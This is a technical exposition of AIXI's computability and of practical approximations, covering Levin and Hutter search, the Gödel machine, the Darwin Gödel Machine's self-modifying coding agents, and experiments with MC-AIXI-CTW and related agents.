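If a program p halts, running it will eventually show this, but running it can never confirm that it runs forever. The question "does p halt?" belongs to the class Σ₁, which consists of questions of the form "is there a number such that…", followed by a condition that a program can check. Here the number is the step at which p halts. The class Π₁ consists of questions of the form "is it true for every number that…", followed by the same kind of condition, and includes "does p run forever?"

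Each higher level adds one more alternation between "for every" and "there is". The statement "p halts on every input" belongs to Π₂ because it means that for every input there is a step at which p halts. Its negation, "there is an input on which p runs forever", belongs to Σ₂.

The class Δₙ contains the questions that can be written in both Σₙ and Πₙ form. Δ₁ contains the questions that a program can answer, and Δ₂ contains those that are limit computable. For questions outside Δ₂, no ordinary program's guesses settle on the right answer in every case. A problem is Π₂-hard if a solution to it would answer every question in Π₂, and such a problem is not limit computable.

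Suppose the values of Left and Right are limit computable. Left is better than Right if there is a margin and a pass after which Left always leads by at least that margin, so whether Left is better is a Σ₂ question. Whether Left is at least as good as Right is a Π₂ question, because it is the negation of whether Right is better. An agent with a fixed rule for ties, such as going Left, has to answer both kinds of question, which places its policy in Δ₃. An agent that accepts any action whose value is within a fixed tolerance of the best doesn't need to detect ties, so its policy can be in Δ₂.

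Leike and Hutter (2017), in *On the Computability of Solomonoff Induction and AIXI*, give upper bounds (the classes that contain the policy) and lower bounds (how hard it is at least):

| Agent | Exact policy | ε-optimal policy |
|---|---|---|
| Knows its environment, which is computable and never ends | Δ₂ | Δ₁ |
| Knows its environment, whose probabilities are only lower semicomputable | Δ₃, and Π₂-hard in one environment | Δ₂, and Σ₁-hard in one environment |
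| AIXI with recursive value | Δ₃, and Σ₁-hard on one machine | Δ₂, and Σ₁-hard on one machine |
| AIXI with iterative value and infinite horizon | Δ₄, and Π₂-hard on one machine | Δ₃, and Π₂-hard on one machine |

An agent that knows a computable environment can calculate an ε-optimal action in finite time, because it can cut off its look-ahead at the effective horizon. AIXI cannot do this, because it has to learn from a mixture whose weights it can never finish adding up. With a fixed finite lifetime and no discounting, the iterative value is no harder to approximate than the recursive one.

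### What the proofs establish about AIXI

AIXI is incomputable on every universal machine. Suppose a program computed its policy. An environment could run this program, give reward 0 as long as the agent acts as AIXI would, and give reward 1 forever once the agent does anything else. This environment would be computable, so ξ would give it some positive weight w. AIXI would receive no reward there, and the value it expected from its own policy would eventually fall below w. But deviating would have an expected value of at least w, so AIXI would deviate from its own policy, which is a contradiction.

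Leike and Hutter prove that ε-optimal AIXI is incomputable only on a machine built for the purpose. This machine gives most of its weight to an environment that may test the agent on whether some program halts. One action gives a reward of 1/2 forever, and the other gives 1 forever if the program halts and 0 otherwise. The values of the two actions differ by at least 1/8, so any agent with ε = 1/9 has to choose correctly, and its choices reveal which programs halt. The anytime algorithm can still approximate this agent. It first selects the action with the safe reward of 1/2, then switches if the program halts while the algorithm is still running.

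The proof that exact policies are Π₂-hard reduces the question of whether a program halts on every input to a choice between two actions, Left and Right. Right gives a reward of 1 forever. Left leads to a mixture of environments, one for each input. Each environment gives a reward of 1 forever if the program halts on its input, and otherwise ends. Left ties with Right only if the program halts on every input, so an agent that breaks ties by going Left would answer a Π₂ question.

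This proof depends on the rule for ties, although Leike and Hutter call that rule irrelevant. An agent that breaks ties by going Right can always go Right, which is optimal and takes no computation. The theorem therefore shows only that one of the optimal policies in this environment is hard to compute.

Both papers and Leike's thesis state in their abstracts that AIXI is not limit computable. The 2015 paper bases this claim on a theorem about the iterative value with discounting, on a specially built machine. The 2017 paper and the thesis adopt the recursive value and repeat the claim, but they prove only that AIXI with this value is incomputable on every machine and Σ₁-hard on one. A Σ₁-hard problem can still be limit computable, as the halting problem is. The Π₂-hardness result does not establish the claim either, because the environment in its proof is not a universal mixture.

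The following argument, which does not appear in these works, closes the gap on a suitable machine. We give every environment program a twin of equal weight that swaps Left and Right at the moment of the test. The twins give the two actions equal value in the rest of the mixture, much as the indifference prior does. If we then add the environment with the test, a tie in the test is also a tie for AIXI. An AIXI that goes Left in ties would then have to answer every Π₂ question, so it is not limit computable. But this argument also fails for an AIXI that goes Right in ties.

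The question remains unresolved for ordinary machines. If ties occurred after only finitely many histories, a program could store an action for each of them, and AIXI's exact policy would be limit computable. Leike and Hutter leave open how often ties occur under the iterative value. The ε-optimal version is limit computable either way, so the anytime algorithm does not depend on the answer.

### What a finite time limit guarantees

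Convergence means that, for any given history, the algorithm settles on a nearly best action as its time limit grows without bound. At any finite time limit, a short program that has not yet produced output may still reverse the ranking of actions.

No general procedure can determine when the agent's estimates are good enough. Suppose a program could decide when the agent may stop refining them, with a guarantee that the agent's loss shrinks to zero over its life. The agent would then be computable, so an environment could run it and reward only deviations from its policy. The agent would learn to expect almost no reward from its policy while a deviation was still worth at least a constant w > 0, so its loss would not shrink to zero. A computable rate of convergence is also impossible, because the agent could use it to calculate when to stop.

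AIXItl has no convergence rate or bound on its total error either, because its proofs do not show how much better the best policy would be. The anytime algorithm also gives a lower bound, but without proofs, because the totals in step 3, before the division, never exceed what the best policy can achieve.

AIXItl has one guarantee that the anytime algorithm lacks, Hutter's theorem comparing its value claims with those of other agents. The anytime algorithm plans by brute force, as model-bounded AIXI does, so a chess program given the same computing time would easily beat it. AIXItl could use the chess program's methods if they came with provable value claims.

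The anytime algorithm can act at once, whereas AIXItl must first examine about 2^n possible proofs. But the anytime algorithm progresses slowly. With two actions and two percepts, a straightforward implementation needs about 4^k · 2^k · k steps for pass k. At a billion steps per second, a day is enough to complete pass 14, which covers programs of at most 14 bits running for 14 steps each.

The programs start from scratch in every cycle, as in model-bounded AIXI, so a fixed time limit becomes less useful as the history grows. After 14 cycles, no program in pass 14 has time to reproduce the history and predict anything new, so all estimates are zero and the agent's choice is arbitrary. The agent needs either more time in every cycle or enough memory to keep every program's state between cycles, as AIXItl does for its policies.

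An agent that converged perfectly to AIXI could still fail in the true environment, because AIXI may explore too little. Tor Lattimore's agent BayesExp adds exploration phases whenever it expects to learn enough from them. In a companion paper, *On the Computability of Solomonoff Induction and Knowledge-Seeking* (2015), Leike and Hutter give a limit computable version of this agent. With suitable discounting, such as by a constant factor per cycle, its average shortfall from the best possible value tends to zero in every computable environment. This guarantee, too, holds only in the limit. Leike would prefer bounds that hold after a finite number of cycles, but notes that these are impossible in such a general setting without further assumptions.

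The anytime algorithm is the better demonstration that AIXI can be approximated, since it works on every machine and needs no axioms. But it is less useful than AIXItl for an agent with fixed computing resources, because AIXItl at least has a theorem comparing it with other agents. Leike suggests speeding up the algorithm with Hutter search, which looks for faster programs that are provably equivalent, and remarks that the result is very similar to AIXItl.

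## Making the search faster

AIXItl and the anytime algorithm give every program on their lists the same running time. A search can be faster if it gives short programs more time than long ones. Leonid Levin published a method of this kind in 1973 for problems whose answers are easy to check. Later methods use proofs when answers are not easy to check, and some can also rewrite their own search procedure.

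### Levin search

Suppose we want to factor 8,051. We can check a proposed pair of factors with one multiplication, so we can run many programs and test everything they print. Levin search does this, giving a program of L bits 2^(i−L) steps in phase i, and stops at the first correct answer. It uses the same schedule as FAST, the procedure behind the speed prior.

No program may be the beginning of another, so the weights 2^(-L) of all programs add up to at most 1. Phase i therefore takes at most 2^i steps. Suppose a 20-bit program finds the factors 83 and 97 in 1,000 steps, including the check. It gets one step in phase 20, two in phase 21 and 1,024 in phase 30, where it finishes. All 30 phases together take fewer than 2^31 steps, or about two seconds at a billion steps per second. An equally fast program of 60 bits would finish in phase 70, and the whole search could take 75,000 years.

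In general, Levin search finds a solution of L bits and T steps within about 2^L · T steps. *A Variation of Levin Search for All Well-Defined Problems* (Chedid, 2017) derives a bound of 2^(L+1) · T, but assumes that the program uses all the steps it gets in the last phase. If the 20-bit program needed 1,025 steps, it would not finish until phase 31, and the search could take close to 2^(L+2) · T steps in total.

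The slowdown depends on the program but not on the number to be factored. If the 20-bit program also works for numbers of 1,000 digits, Levin search is at most about four million times slower than that program, even if nobody knows that the program exists. For longer programs, the slowdown soon becomes too large to be practical. In 1985, Ray Solomonoff proposed reducing it by reusing earlier solutions. A program that combines two 1,000-bit routines takes about 2,000 bits to write in full. If it can refer to each routine by its position in a library of 1,024, it needs only about 20 bits, plus the code that combines them.

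Levin search cannot choose AIXI's actions, because there is no quick way to check that an action is the best one. An agent also cannot compare policies by trying them out. Schmidhuber (2003) points out in *Gödel Machines* that measuring a policy's lifelong reward takes a whole life, so the agent could test only one.

### Hutter search

Hutter (2002), in *The Fastest and Shortest Algorithm for All Well-Defined Problems*, replaces the check with a proof. The user supplies a specification, which can be a slow program or any other formal definition of a function. Hutter search then runs three processes in parallel:

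- Process A, with 10 percent of the computing time, goes through all proofs in an axiom system. It looks for proofs that a program p matches the specification on every input and never takes longer than a time bound t_p. Whenever it finds one, it adds p and t_p to a list.
- Process B, also with 10 percent, calculates the listed time bounds for the current input x. It divides its time among them as Levin search does, and records which program has the lowest bound so far.
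- Process C, with 80 percent, runs that program for 1 step, then 2, then 4, and so on. Each time it starts again with whichever program now has the lowest bound. When a run finishes, process C prints the result and stops the search.

For every program p that provably matches the specification and has a provable time bound t_p, the theorem states that

$$\text{time}(x)\;\le\;5\cdot t_p(x)+d_p\cdot\text{time}_{t_p}(x)+c_p$$

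$$d_p=40\cdot2^{\ell(p)+\ell(t_p)},\qquad c_p=40\cdot2^{\ell(\text{proof})+1}\cdot O\big(\ell(\text{proof})^2\big)$$

Here time_{t_p}(x) is the time needed to calculate the bound itself, and ℓ(proof) is the length of the proof.

The factor of 5 comes from the repeated restarts. Once process B has selected p, process C finishes in a run of at most 2 · t_p(x) steps. All its runs together, including the unfinished ones, take fewer than 4 · t_p(x) steps. Since process C gets 80 percent of the time, the total is at most 5 · t_p(x).

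Multiplying two n × n matrices by the standard method takes about 2n³ steps. Volker Strassen found a method that takes a constant times n^2.81. Nobody knows whether any method takes only n² log n steps. If one does, and has the required proofs, Hutter search already takes at most 5 times as long for large enough n.

The exponential time needed to find the program is now in the constants c_p and d_p. The constant c_p is the same for every input. The constant d_p multiplies only the time needed to calculate the bound, and a formula such as 2n³ takes hardly any longer to calculate for large n than for small n. Process A doesn't depend on the input, so the search can keep A's list and spend the time c_p only once.

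But the constants are enormous. If the fast program has 200 bits, its time bound 50 bits and the proof 1,000 bits, then d_p is about 10^77 and c_p about 10^309. On a problem with checkable answers, Levin search would take up to 2^202 (about 6 × 10^60) times as long as the fast program. Hutter search would be faster than Levin search only on inputs where the fast program needs more than about 10^248 steps. Hutter concedes that the constants seem to rule out a direct implementation, and hopes that better theorem provers will reduce them.

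Chedid claims to remove the additive constant by searching through proofs on Levin's schedule, for a total running time of t_p(x) times the square of the proof's length. His derivation assumes that the search stops within t_p(x) steps. But the search reaches 1,000-bit proofs only in a phase of about 2^1000 steps, however easy the input is, so the constant remains.

Some programs have no time bound that is quick to calculate. For these, Hutter search can use the program's actual running time as the bound, but d_p multiplies that running time, so the search loses its advantage over Levin search. Hutter describes AIXItl as a precursor of this case.

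### Applying Hutter search to AIXI

Leike suggests using Hutter search to speed up the anytime algorithm. This requires specifying a function that some program can compute. The action on which the anytime algorithm eventually settles won't work if the agent's tolerance for error shrinks towards zero over its life, because no program computes this action for every history. Process A would then list nothing, and the search would never produce an action.

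We could instead ask for any action whose value is within ε of the best. Several actions may meet this condition, so process A would have to search for proofs about values under ξ rather than proofs that two programs are equivalent. The result would resemble AIXItl and overlook good policies for the same reasons.

A third specification works. It takes a history and a number k, and returns the action that the anytime algorithm has chosen after pass k. Every pass is finite, so a program can compute this function. Hutter search then looks for faster programs that provably return the same action for every history and every k. The actions do not change, so the agent's value still approaches AIXI's as k grows.

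The gain would probably be small. In the earlier example, the anytime algorithm needed about 8^k · k steps for pass k and completed pass 14 in a day. Finding an equivalent program that needed only 4^k steps would be remarkable. Even with such a program, and with c_p and d_p equal to zero, Hutter search would reach only pass 21 in a day, which covers environment programs of at most 21 bits.

Hutter search also excludes most good ideas because it requires the same output. For example, it cannot use a chess program that plays better than pass 14, because that program chooses different moves.

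Hutter search depends less on its axioms than AIXItl does. AIXItl cannot act until it has proved something about a policy, while process C starts by running the specification. We can also give the search the anytime algorithm's time bound at the start, so it never switches to a program with a worse bound. If the axioms are too weak to prove anything useful, the agent takes the same actions as before, and its running time is at most five times that bound.

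Hutter search also works on U′, the machine that defines the Gödel prior and leaves AIXItl with no policies. The search only has to prove that two programs agree. If they agree on the ordinary machine, they also agree on U′, because a contradiction in PA would make U′ overwrite both outputs in the same way. PA can prove this, so the search can still find faster programs. Hutter search cannot adopt the shortcut of skipping the contradiction search when simulating environments on U′, because PA cannot prove that this never changes an action. The agent therefore acts correctly but more slowly than it could.

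Even false axioms do little harm in Hutter search as long as the proof system is consistent and includes PA. Suppose process B has calculated that program p needs at most 500 steps on the current input. PA can prove whether p finishes within 500 steps with the right output, because this is a finite computation. If p failed, PA would prove that it failed, which would contradict the proof that p matches the specification. Such a system therefore never leads to a wrong output, and weak axioms only make the search slower. In AIXItl, by contrast, the false axiom "PA is inconsistent" was enough to put a worse policy in control.

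### The Gödel machine

Schmidhuber objects that the proof searches in AIXItl and Hutter search are fixed, so they can never remove their own slowdowns, which he says typically far exceed a factor of 10^1000. His Gödel machine can rewrite any part of its software, including its proof search.

The machine starts with a proof searcher and a policy for acting, which can be any learning algorithm. Its axioms describe the hardware, the initial software, whatever the designer knows about the environment, and a utility function such as the expected reward over the rest of the machine's life. The searcher looks for a rewrite of the software and a proof of a "target theorem", which states that the utility of making the rewrite now is higher than that of leaving the software unchanged. The machine makes the rewrite as soon as the searcher finds such a proof.

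If the machine keeps its current software, it continues to search and may make a better rewrite later. A proof of the target theorem therefore shows that the rewrite is better than waiting for another one. Schmidhuber calls this global optimality, but the comparison covers only what the current searcher might find later. There may be a far better program whose benefit cannot be proved from the axioms. Schmidhuber also assumes only that the axioms are consistent, which is not enough. A consistent system with a false axiom may prove a harmful rewrite useful, because expected future reward is not a finite computation that Peano arithmetic can check.

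The initial proof searcher is faster than the one in AIXItl because it applies Levin search to programs that write proofs, rather than going through all proofs by length. Suppose a 50-bit program can write a 1,000-bit proof in a million steps. The searcher finds the proof within about 10^21 steps, or some 36,000 years at a billion steps per second, while going through all proofs of that length would take more than 10^300 steps. AIXItl and Hutter search could use this method too, since it does not require a machine that rewrites itself.

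Schmidhuber also criticises Hutter search for proving that a program is correct on every input when only one input matters, and for being unable to maximise reward. AIXItl does maximise reward, but it must finish its setup first. He imagines an environment where the best policy is to keep pressing a lever. A Gödel machine that starts with AIXItl as its policy could quickly prove that it should interrupt the setup and press the lever.

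The example shows why computing time should count towards an agent's utility. However, the example gives the Gödel machine axioms from which it can prove that pressing the lever is worthwhile, while AIXItl would have to learn this from experience. A designer who knew about the lever could also write a simple program to press it.

The Gödel machine has no counterpart to AIXItl's optimality theorem. If the machine never proves a target theorem, it keeps its initial policy, and Schmidhuber acknowledges that some environments and utility functions make such a proof impossible. Löb's theorem is also an obstacle whenever a rewrite will rely on proofs in the machine's axiom system.

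### Tests instead of proofs

*Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026) reports that the Gödel machine could not feasibly be implemented until powerful language-model agents appeared. These newer systems do not require a proof that a change is beneficial. Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Darwin Gödel Machine*, argue that such a proof is impossible in practice for most changes to an AI system, because their effects depend on how the underlying model responds. Their system makes a change first and then tests it.

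It starts with a single coding agent, which consists of a language model, a tool for running commands and a tool for editing files. The agent can change its own code but not the model. The experiments ran for 80 iterations, each with three steps:

1. The system picks an agent from an archive, favouring agents with high scores and few descendants.
2. This agent studies the logs of its own benchmark attempts, proposes a new feature and adds it to its code, which creates a new agent.
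3. The system tests the new agent on coding tasks and archives it if it runs and can still edit code.

Low-scoring agents remain in the archive because a change with no immediate benefit may make a later improvement possible. The archive is meant to keep the search from getting stuck at a local optimum, where every small change makes the agent worse even though a much better design exists.

The score rose from 20.0 to 50.0 percent on SWE-bench Verified, a set of tasks in existing Python projects, and from 14.2 to 30.7 percent on Polyglot, which covers several programming languages. The successful changes included better editing tools and ways of handling long texts. Zhang and colleagues tested one version in which the original agent made all the changes and another that kept no archive and always modified the latest agent. Both did worse than the full system, which is good evidence that self-modification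 and the archive each contributed.

The scores need some caution because, as Zhang and colleagues note, the models had probably seen SWE-bench tasks in training. This affects the final score more than the improvement, since the first and last agents both ran on the same 2024 model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Picking the best of many agents also favours lucky ones. If an agent can solve half of all such tasks, its score on a sample of 100 has a standard error of five percentage points, so the highest of 80 scores probably overstates the ability of the agent that achieved it.

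Unlike a proof of the target theorem, which would cover all later consequences of a rewrite, a benchmark score covers only the tasks in the test. The Darwin Gödel Machine relies on the assumption that an agent that is better at coding tasks is also better at improving itself. This is plausible because modifying its own code is a coding task, but an agent may do well on the benchmark and still be a poor starting point for further changes.

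The Huxley-Gödel Machine, which Wang and colleagues published later in 2025, addresses this weakness by rating each agent on the performance of its descendants. This measure favours an agent that scores 45 percent and whose descendants average 55 over one that scores 50 and whose descendants average 40. *Hierarchical Self-Improvement* (2026) reports a theorem that, under certain assumptions, knowing the true value of this measure is enough to simulate a Gödel machine. In practice the system has to estimate that value from the descendants it has already produced, so the theorem does not restore the guarantee that a proof would give.

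The Darwin Gödel Machine cannot change how it selects agents or maintains its archive, so Schmidhuber's objection to fixed search procedures also applies to it. According to *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent*, the related systems Gödel Agent and Hyperagents can edit the procedure they use to modify themselves. Live-SWE-Agent, described in *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026), changes its own tools while working on a task.

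All these systems test changes on tasks they can repeat. When a coding agent fails a test, it has used some computing time, and the next agent can start from the same files. AIXI's setting doesn't allow restarts, because every action becomes part of the agent's only history, and some mistakes are permanent.

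## Restricted approximations that have been run

MC-AIXI-CTW was the first approximation of AIXI to run on real problems. It learns from a single history and needs no restarts. *A Monte-Carlo AIXI Approximation* (Veness, Ng and colleagues, 2011) builds it by replacing both parts of AIXI with methods that need less computation. Context tree weighting (CTW), a method from data compression, replaces the mixture over all programs with an average over models with a short memory. Monte Carlo tree search replaces the exhaustive look-ahead with random samples of possible futures, concentrating on the promising ones.

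### Averaging over context trees

The agent writes its history as a string of bits and predicts each new percept bit from the most recent ones, which form its context. A model is a binary tree that branches on the latest bit, then on the one before it, and so on up to a maximum depth *D*. Some branches can end early, so a model may use a long context in one situation and a short one in another. At the end of each branch, the model counts the zeros and ones that have followed that context. After *a* zeros and *b* ones, the probability it assigns to the next bit being 1 is (*b* + 1/2)/(*a* + *b* + 1).

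Suppose an agent can go Left or Right, and each percept is a one-bit reward. In its first seven cycles the agent alternates, starting with Left. Left always gives 0 and Right always gives 1. With D = 2, a model can look at the current action and at the previous reward. The first cycle only supplies context, which leaves six rewards to predict. There are five possible models:

| What the model looks at | Prior weight | Probability of the six rewards | Posterior weight | Chance that Right pays next | Chance that Left pays next |
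|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1/2 | 5/1024 | 1/21 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| Action | 1/8 | 25/256 | 5/21 | 7/8 | 1/8 |
| Action, and previous reward if going Right | 1/8 | 25/256 | 5/21 | 7/8 | 1/8 |
| Action, and previous reward if going Left | 1/8 | 25/256 | 5/21 | 7/8 | 1/2 |
| Action and previous reward | 1/8 | 25/256 | 5/21 | 7/8 | 1/2 |
| Average of all five | | | | 6/7 | 9/28 |

Each tree has a prior weight of 2^−n, where n is the number of bits needed to describe it, so smaller trees start with more weight. A model that uses the action gives three 1s in a row a probability of 1/2 · 3/4 · 5/6 = 5/16. It gives the three 0s the same probability, so the probability of all six rewards is 25/256. After these six rewards, the model that ignores the action has lost nearly all its weight.

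The last reward was 0, but every Left counted so far followed a reward of 1. The two models that use the previous reward to predict the result of Left therefore have no data for this case and predict 1/2, which makes the average closer to 1/2 for Left than for Right.

Listing the models soon becomes impossible. There are 458,330 of them at depth 5, and the experiments used depths from 32 to 96. CTW gets the exact average without a list by storing one number at each node n of a single tree:

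$$P_w(n)=\tfrac12 P_{KT}(n)+\tfrac12 P_w(n0)\,P_w(n1)$$

Here P_KT(n) is the probability that the counting rule assigns to all the bits seen in context n, and n0 and n1 are the contexts that are one bit longer. The first term covers the models that stop at n, and the second covers those that use longer contexts. At the maximum depth, P_w equals P_KT. In the example, the top node has the value 1/2 · 5/1024 + 1/2 · 5/16 · 5/16 = 105/2048, which equals the sum over the five models. If Right gives a reward again, the value becomes 90/2048, so the predicted probability of that reward is 90/105 = 6/7. A new bit changes only the nodes on the path of its own context, so the number of steps per update is proportional to D.

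Veness and colleagues adapted CTW to agents in two ways. They used action bits as context without having the trees predict them, and they gave each percept bit its own tree to avoid confusing observation bits with reward bits.

The counts summarise the whole history, so the time per cycle does not grow as the history gets longer. Model-bounded AIXI, by contrast, reruns its models from the beginning every cycle.

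### Planning by sampling

The planning algorithm, ρUCT, builds a tree of possible futures by repeating four steps:

1. Start from the current history and move down the tree. Choose actions by the rule below, and draw each percept at random from the context trees' predictions.
2. On reaching a history that is not yet in the tree, add it.
3. Continue with random actions and sampled percepts up to the horizon.
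4. Add the rewards collected to the running averages of all the nodes on the path.

When time runs out, the agent takes the action with the highest average. During the search, it selects the action a that maximises

$$\frac{\hat V(ha)}{m(\beta-\alpha)}+C\sqrt{\frac{\log T(h)}{T(ha)}}$$

where V̂(ha) is the average total reward after taking action a in history h, m is the remaining horizon, rewards lie between α and β, and T counts visits. The constant C sets how much the search favours actions it has rarely tried. Suppose C is 1 and the search has tried Left 80 times and Right 20 times, with scaled averages of 0.6 and 0.5. Left then scores 0.84 and Right 0.98, so the next simulation tries Right.

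The context trees also learn from the simulated percepts, so each simulation includes what the agent would learn along the way, which preserves AIXI's reason to explore. The agent reverses these updates after each simulation. As the number of simulations grows, the averages converge to the values that an exhaustive look-ahead would give for the same mixture.

In tic-tac-toe, with nine actions, 19,683 possible observations and a horizon of nine, an exhaustive look-ahead would cover about 10^47 sequences of actions and observations, not counting rewards. MC-AIXI-CTW played close to optimally with only 2,500 simulations per move.

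### The experiments

Veness and colleagues tested the agent on eight small problems and a version of Pac-Man, without giving it the rules. It first learned while taking many random actions, then played 5,000 cycles without exploration, scored by average reward per cycle. The table gives the resources it needed for near-optimal play on a workstation with eight processor cores. The last column is for a simpler planner that averages random futures for each action without building a search tree.

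| Problem | Cycles of experience | Simulations per decision | Seconds per decision | Score | Score without a tree |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1d maze | 5,000 | 250 | 0.1 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Cheese maze | 2,500 | 500 | 0.5 | 1.28 | 1.25 |
| Tiger | 25,000 | 25,000 | 10.6 | 1.12 | 1.11 |
| Extended tiger | 50,000 | 25,000 | 12.6 | 3.97 | −0.97 |
| 4 × 4 grid | 25,000 | 500 | 0.3 | 0.24 | 0.24 |
| Tic-tac-toe | 500,000 | 2,500 | 4.1 | 0.60 | 0.59 |
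| Biased rock-paper-scissors | 10,000 | 5,000 | 2.5 | 0.25 | 0.20 |
| Kuhn poker | 5,000,000 | 250 | 0.1 | 0.06 | 0.06 |

In tic-tac-toe the opponent moves at random and a win gives 2 points. A win takes at least three moves, so no player can average more than 0.67 points per move. Kuhn poker has three cards and two players, and the opponent plays an equilibrium strategy that no reply can exploit. The best average a player can get against it is 1/18, or about 0.06.

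The opponent in rock-paper-scissors plays at random, except that it repeats rock after winning with rock. The best reply is to play scissors until the opponent wins with rock, then play paper. This earns an average of 0.25 per round, which the agent also scored.

Planning mattered most in the extended tiger problem, where a tiger is behind one of two doors and gold is behind the other. The agent can hear where the tiger is only while sitting but must stand to open a door, so it has to listen, stand and open in that order. The planner without a search tree failed to do this. On most of the other problems the two planners did about equally well, so those results mainly test the context trees.

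Veness and colleagues compared MC-AIXI-CTW with two other agents that learn a model from the history. U-Tree, from 1996, groups histories into states and splits a state when a statistical test finds that its histories lead to different rewards. Active-LZ, from 2010, predicts with a method related to Lempel-Ziv file compression. MC-AIXI-CTW matched or beat both on every problem they ran on. Active-LZ could not play tic-tac-toe because it has to list every possible percept in every cycle, and U-Tree became too slow for long runs. On small problems, both need less computation per decision than MC-AIXI-CTW. Veness and colleagues wrote their own version of U-Tree because no public one existed, and they tuned the settings of both U-Tree and MC-AIXI-CTW for each problem.

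Half a million moves is a lot of practice for tic-tac-toe, and five million cycles is even more for a three-card game. Context trees learn slowly because they treat each context separately. Learning about one board does not help the agent with the same board rotated by 90 degrees, whereas a short program could state the rule for both.

Pac-Man was the hardest test. The agent moves through a 17 × 17 maze with four ghosts, and the game has about 10^60 states. The agent sees only nearby walls and any food or ghosts in its line of sight, and it has a rough sense of smell for food. Over about 250,000 cycles it learned to avoid walls, find food and run from ghosts, and its score rose with both experience and search time. It did not learn to chase ghosts after eating a power pill, and it sometimes behaved erratically in long, empty corridors. One cycle takes 26 bits, so its 96-bit context covered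 less than four cycles, too short a span for it to know which parts of the maze it had already emptied. It also planned only four cycles ahead. Veness and colleagues report no competing score and do not know the best possible one, so it is unclear how well the agent played.

### The guarantee that survives

The convergence theorem for ξ covers every computable environment, but the one for MC-AIXI-CTW covers only those in which the next percept depends on the last n cycles alone, by a fixed rule. If the trees are deep enough to hold those cycles, the total expected squared error of the predictions grows no faster than the logarithm of the number of cycles, so the average error per cycle goes to zero.

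A second theorem shows that the agent's estimate of any fixed policy's value also becomes accurate on average. The agent's own policy may still be poor, because the agent can estimate that policy's value accurately while being wrong about actions it never takes.

Near-optimal behavior also requires that no mistake be permanent. For a countable set of such environments, an agent that plans to the end of its life earns an average reward that approaches the best possible as its lifetime grows. Veness and colleagues concede that the argument is not fully rigorous for their agent, whose counting rule in effect mixes over a continuum of probabilities. When run, it also planned only 2 to 12 cycles ahead and relied on random actions for much of its exploration.

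More computing time brings MC-AIXI-CTW closer to the best agent for its own mixture, but not to AIXI. For example, an environment might give a reward of 1 in cycles 1, 4, 9, 16 and so on, and 0 in all others. A very short program generates this sequence, so AIXI would learn it. MC-AIXI-CTW fails once the gaps between rewards exceed its context, because the context then contains the same string of zeros before a reward as before another zero. A deeper tree delays this failure but does not prevent it. Veness and colleagues add that the agent could not realistically handle images or sound, which would require very large trees and far too much experience.

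### Logical features instead of recent bits

The agent can remember more if its trees branch on facts about the whole history instead of its latest bits. *A Direct Approximation of AIXI Using Logical State Abstractions* (Yang-Zhao, Wang and Ng, 2022) does this with predicates, which are yes-or-no questions written in a formal logic. A predicate might concern how often the agent chose a certain action in the last 50 steps. The paper's agent, Φ-AIXI-CTW, first narrows a large set of predicates to those that best indicate when a particular reward is likely. The same recursion then averages over all the trees that these predicates can form, and the agent plans with ρUCT.

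On four simple problems, the agent did as well as or better than U-Tree and another method based on decision trees. The main test was a simulated epidemic among 1,133 people joined by 5,451 contacts, taken from an email network. The agent started with 1,489 predicates. At each step it could do nothing, or vaccinate or quarantine a fifth or more of the network. Each observation lists a positive, negative or missing test result for every person, which takes about 1,800 bits, far more than a 96-bit context can hold.

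Φ-AIXI-CTW learned to end the epidemic, mostly by quarantine when the vaccine was weak and by vaccination when it was strong. The two competing methods did not improve with experience. But the agent kept vaccinating people who already had the maximum immunity, because none of its predicates recorded who had received two doses. It also did not improve when random forests, a standard method, selected the predicates. Its success therefore depended heavily on which predicates were available and how they were selected.

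Yang-Zhao and colleagues call the agent the richest direct approximation of AIXI at the time. It follows AIXI's design, with a weighted mixture and look-ahead, but like MC-AIXI-CTW it does not approach AIXI, because its mixture can contain only environments that the available predicates can describe.

### Adding models while the agent runs

*Dynamic Knowledge Injection for AIXI Agents* (Yang-Zhao, Ng and Hutter, 2023) describes the next agent in this line. A human operator can add models the agent lacks at any time while it is running, and remove old ones when memory runs short. The difficulty is deciding how much weight to give a new model that has no record of predictions.

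When DynamicHedgeAIXI adds a new model, it treats that model as if it had predicted exactly as well as the whole mixture so far. Suppose the existing models started with a total weight of 1, and their record of predictions has reduced this to 1/1000. A new model with an initial weight of 0.1 then enters with a weight of 0.1 · 1/1000, or about 9 percent of the new total. Without this scaling, it would hold 99 percent of the total before making a single prediction. After it enters, every model gains or loses weight according to how well it predicts the rewards.

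Each model also comes with its own policy. The agent rates an action by taking a weighted average of the models' reward estimates, where each estimate assumes that the agent will then follow that model's policy. AIXI's look-ahead instead finds one plan for the whole mixture. Using a separate policy for each model can remove the reason to explore, as the three-program example from the beginning shows.

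With a horizon of two, AIXI goes Right first, because it can learn from the reward whether Right is worth repeating. Suppose DynamicHedgeAIXI has programs A, B and C as its models, each with its own best policy. It then rates Left at about 0.98 and Right at about 0.97, so it goes Left. The rating for Left includes the reward that B predicts for switching to Right in the second cycle, although the agent would not know by then that B is true.

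Yang-Zhao, Ng and Hutter prove that the agent's value converges relative to the best sequence of models available to it. In experiments that included epidemic control, the agent quickly made use of new models that improved its performance. The agent does not search for models itself, so whether it comes closer to AIXI over time depends on the operator.

### Predicting oneself instead of planning

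Search took up to 12.6 seconds per decision in MC-AIXI-CTW, and Veness and colleagues found one way to make it more efficient. In the cheese maze, they trained a context tree to predict the search's choices, then used the tree's predictions instead of random actions in step 3. The agent received more reward with the same number of simulations.

Self-AIXI extends this idea by replacing the entire search with self-prediction. In *Self-Predictive Universal AI*, Catt, Grau Moya and colleagues (2023) give the agent a mixture over policies as well as one over environments. The agent updates the policy mixture on its own actions, so it learns to predict its own behavior. For each available action, it estimates the reward it would receive if it then behaved as predicted, and it takes the action with the highest estimate. Each choice can improve on the predicted behavior, and later choices build on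 the improvement as the agent learns to predict it.

*Self-Predictive Universal AI* proves that Self-AIXI converges to AIXI, but only under strong assumptions about situations the agent never enters. The three-program example shows why these assumptions matter. With a horizon of two, an agent that considers either action equally likely for its second move values Left at about 0.75 and Right at about 0.74. It goes Left, learns nothing about Right, and learns to expect itself to go Left. To see the benefit of exploring, it would have to predict that it would react sensibly to the reward from Right, which it has never received. The 2025 paper *Universal AI maximizes Variational Empowerment* likewise notes that Self-AIXI must still gather the right data about its environment.

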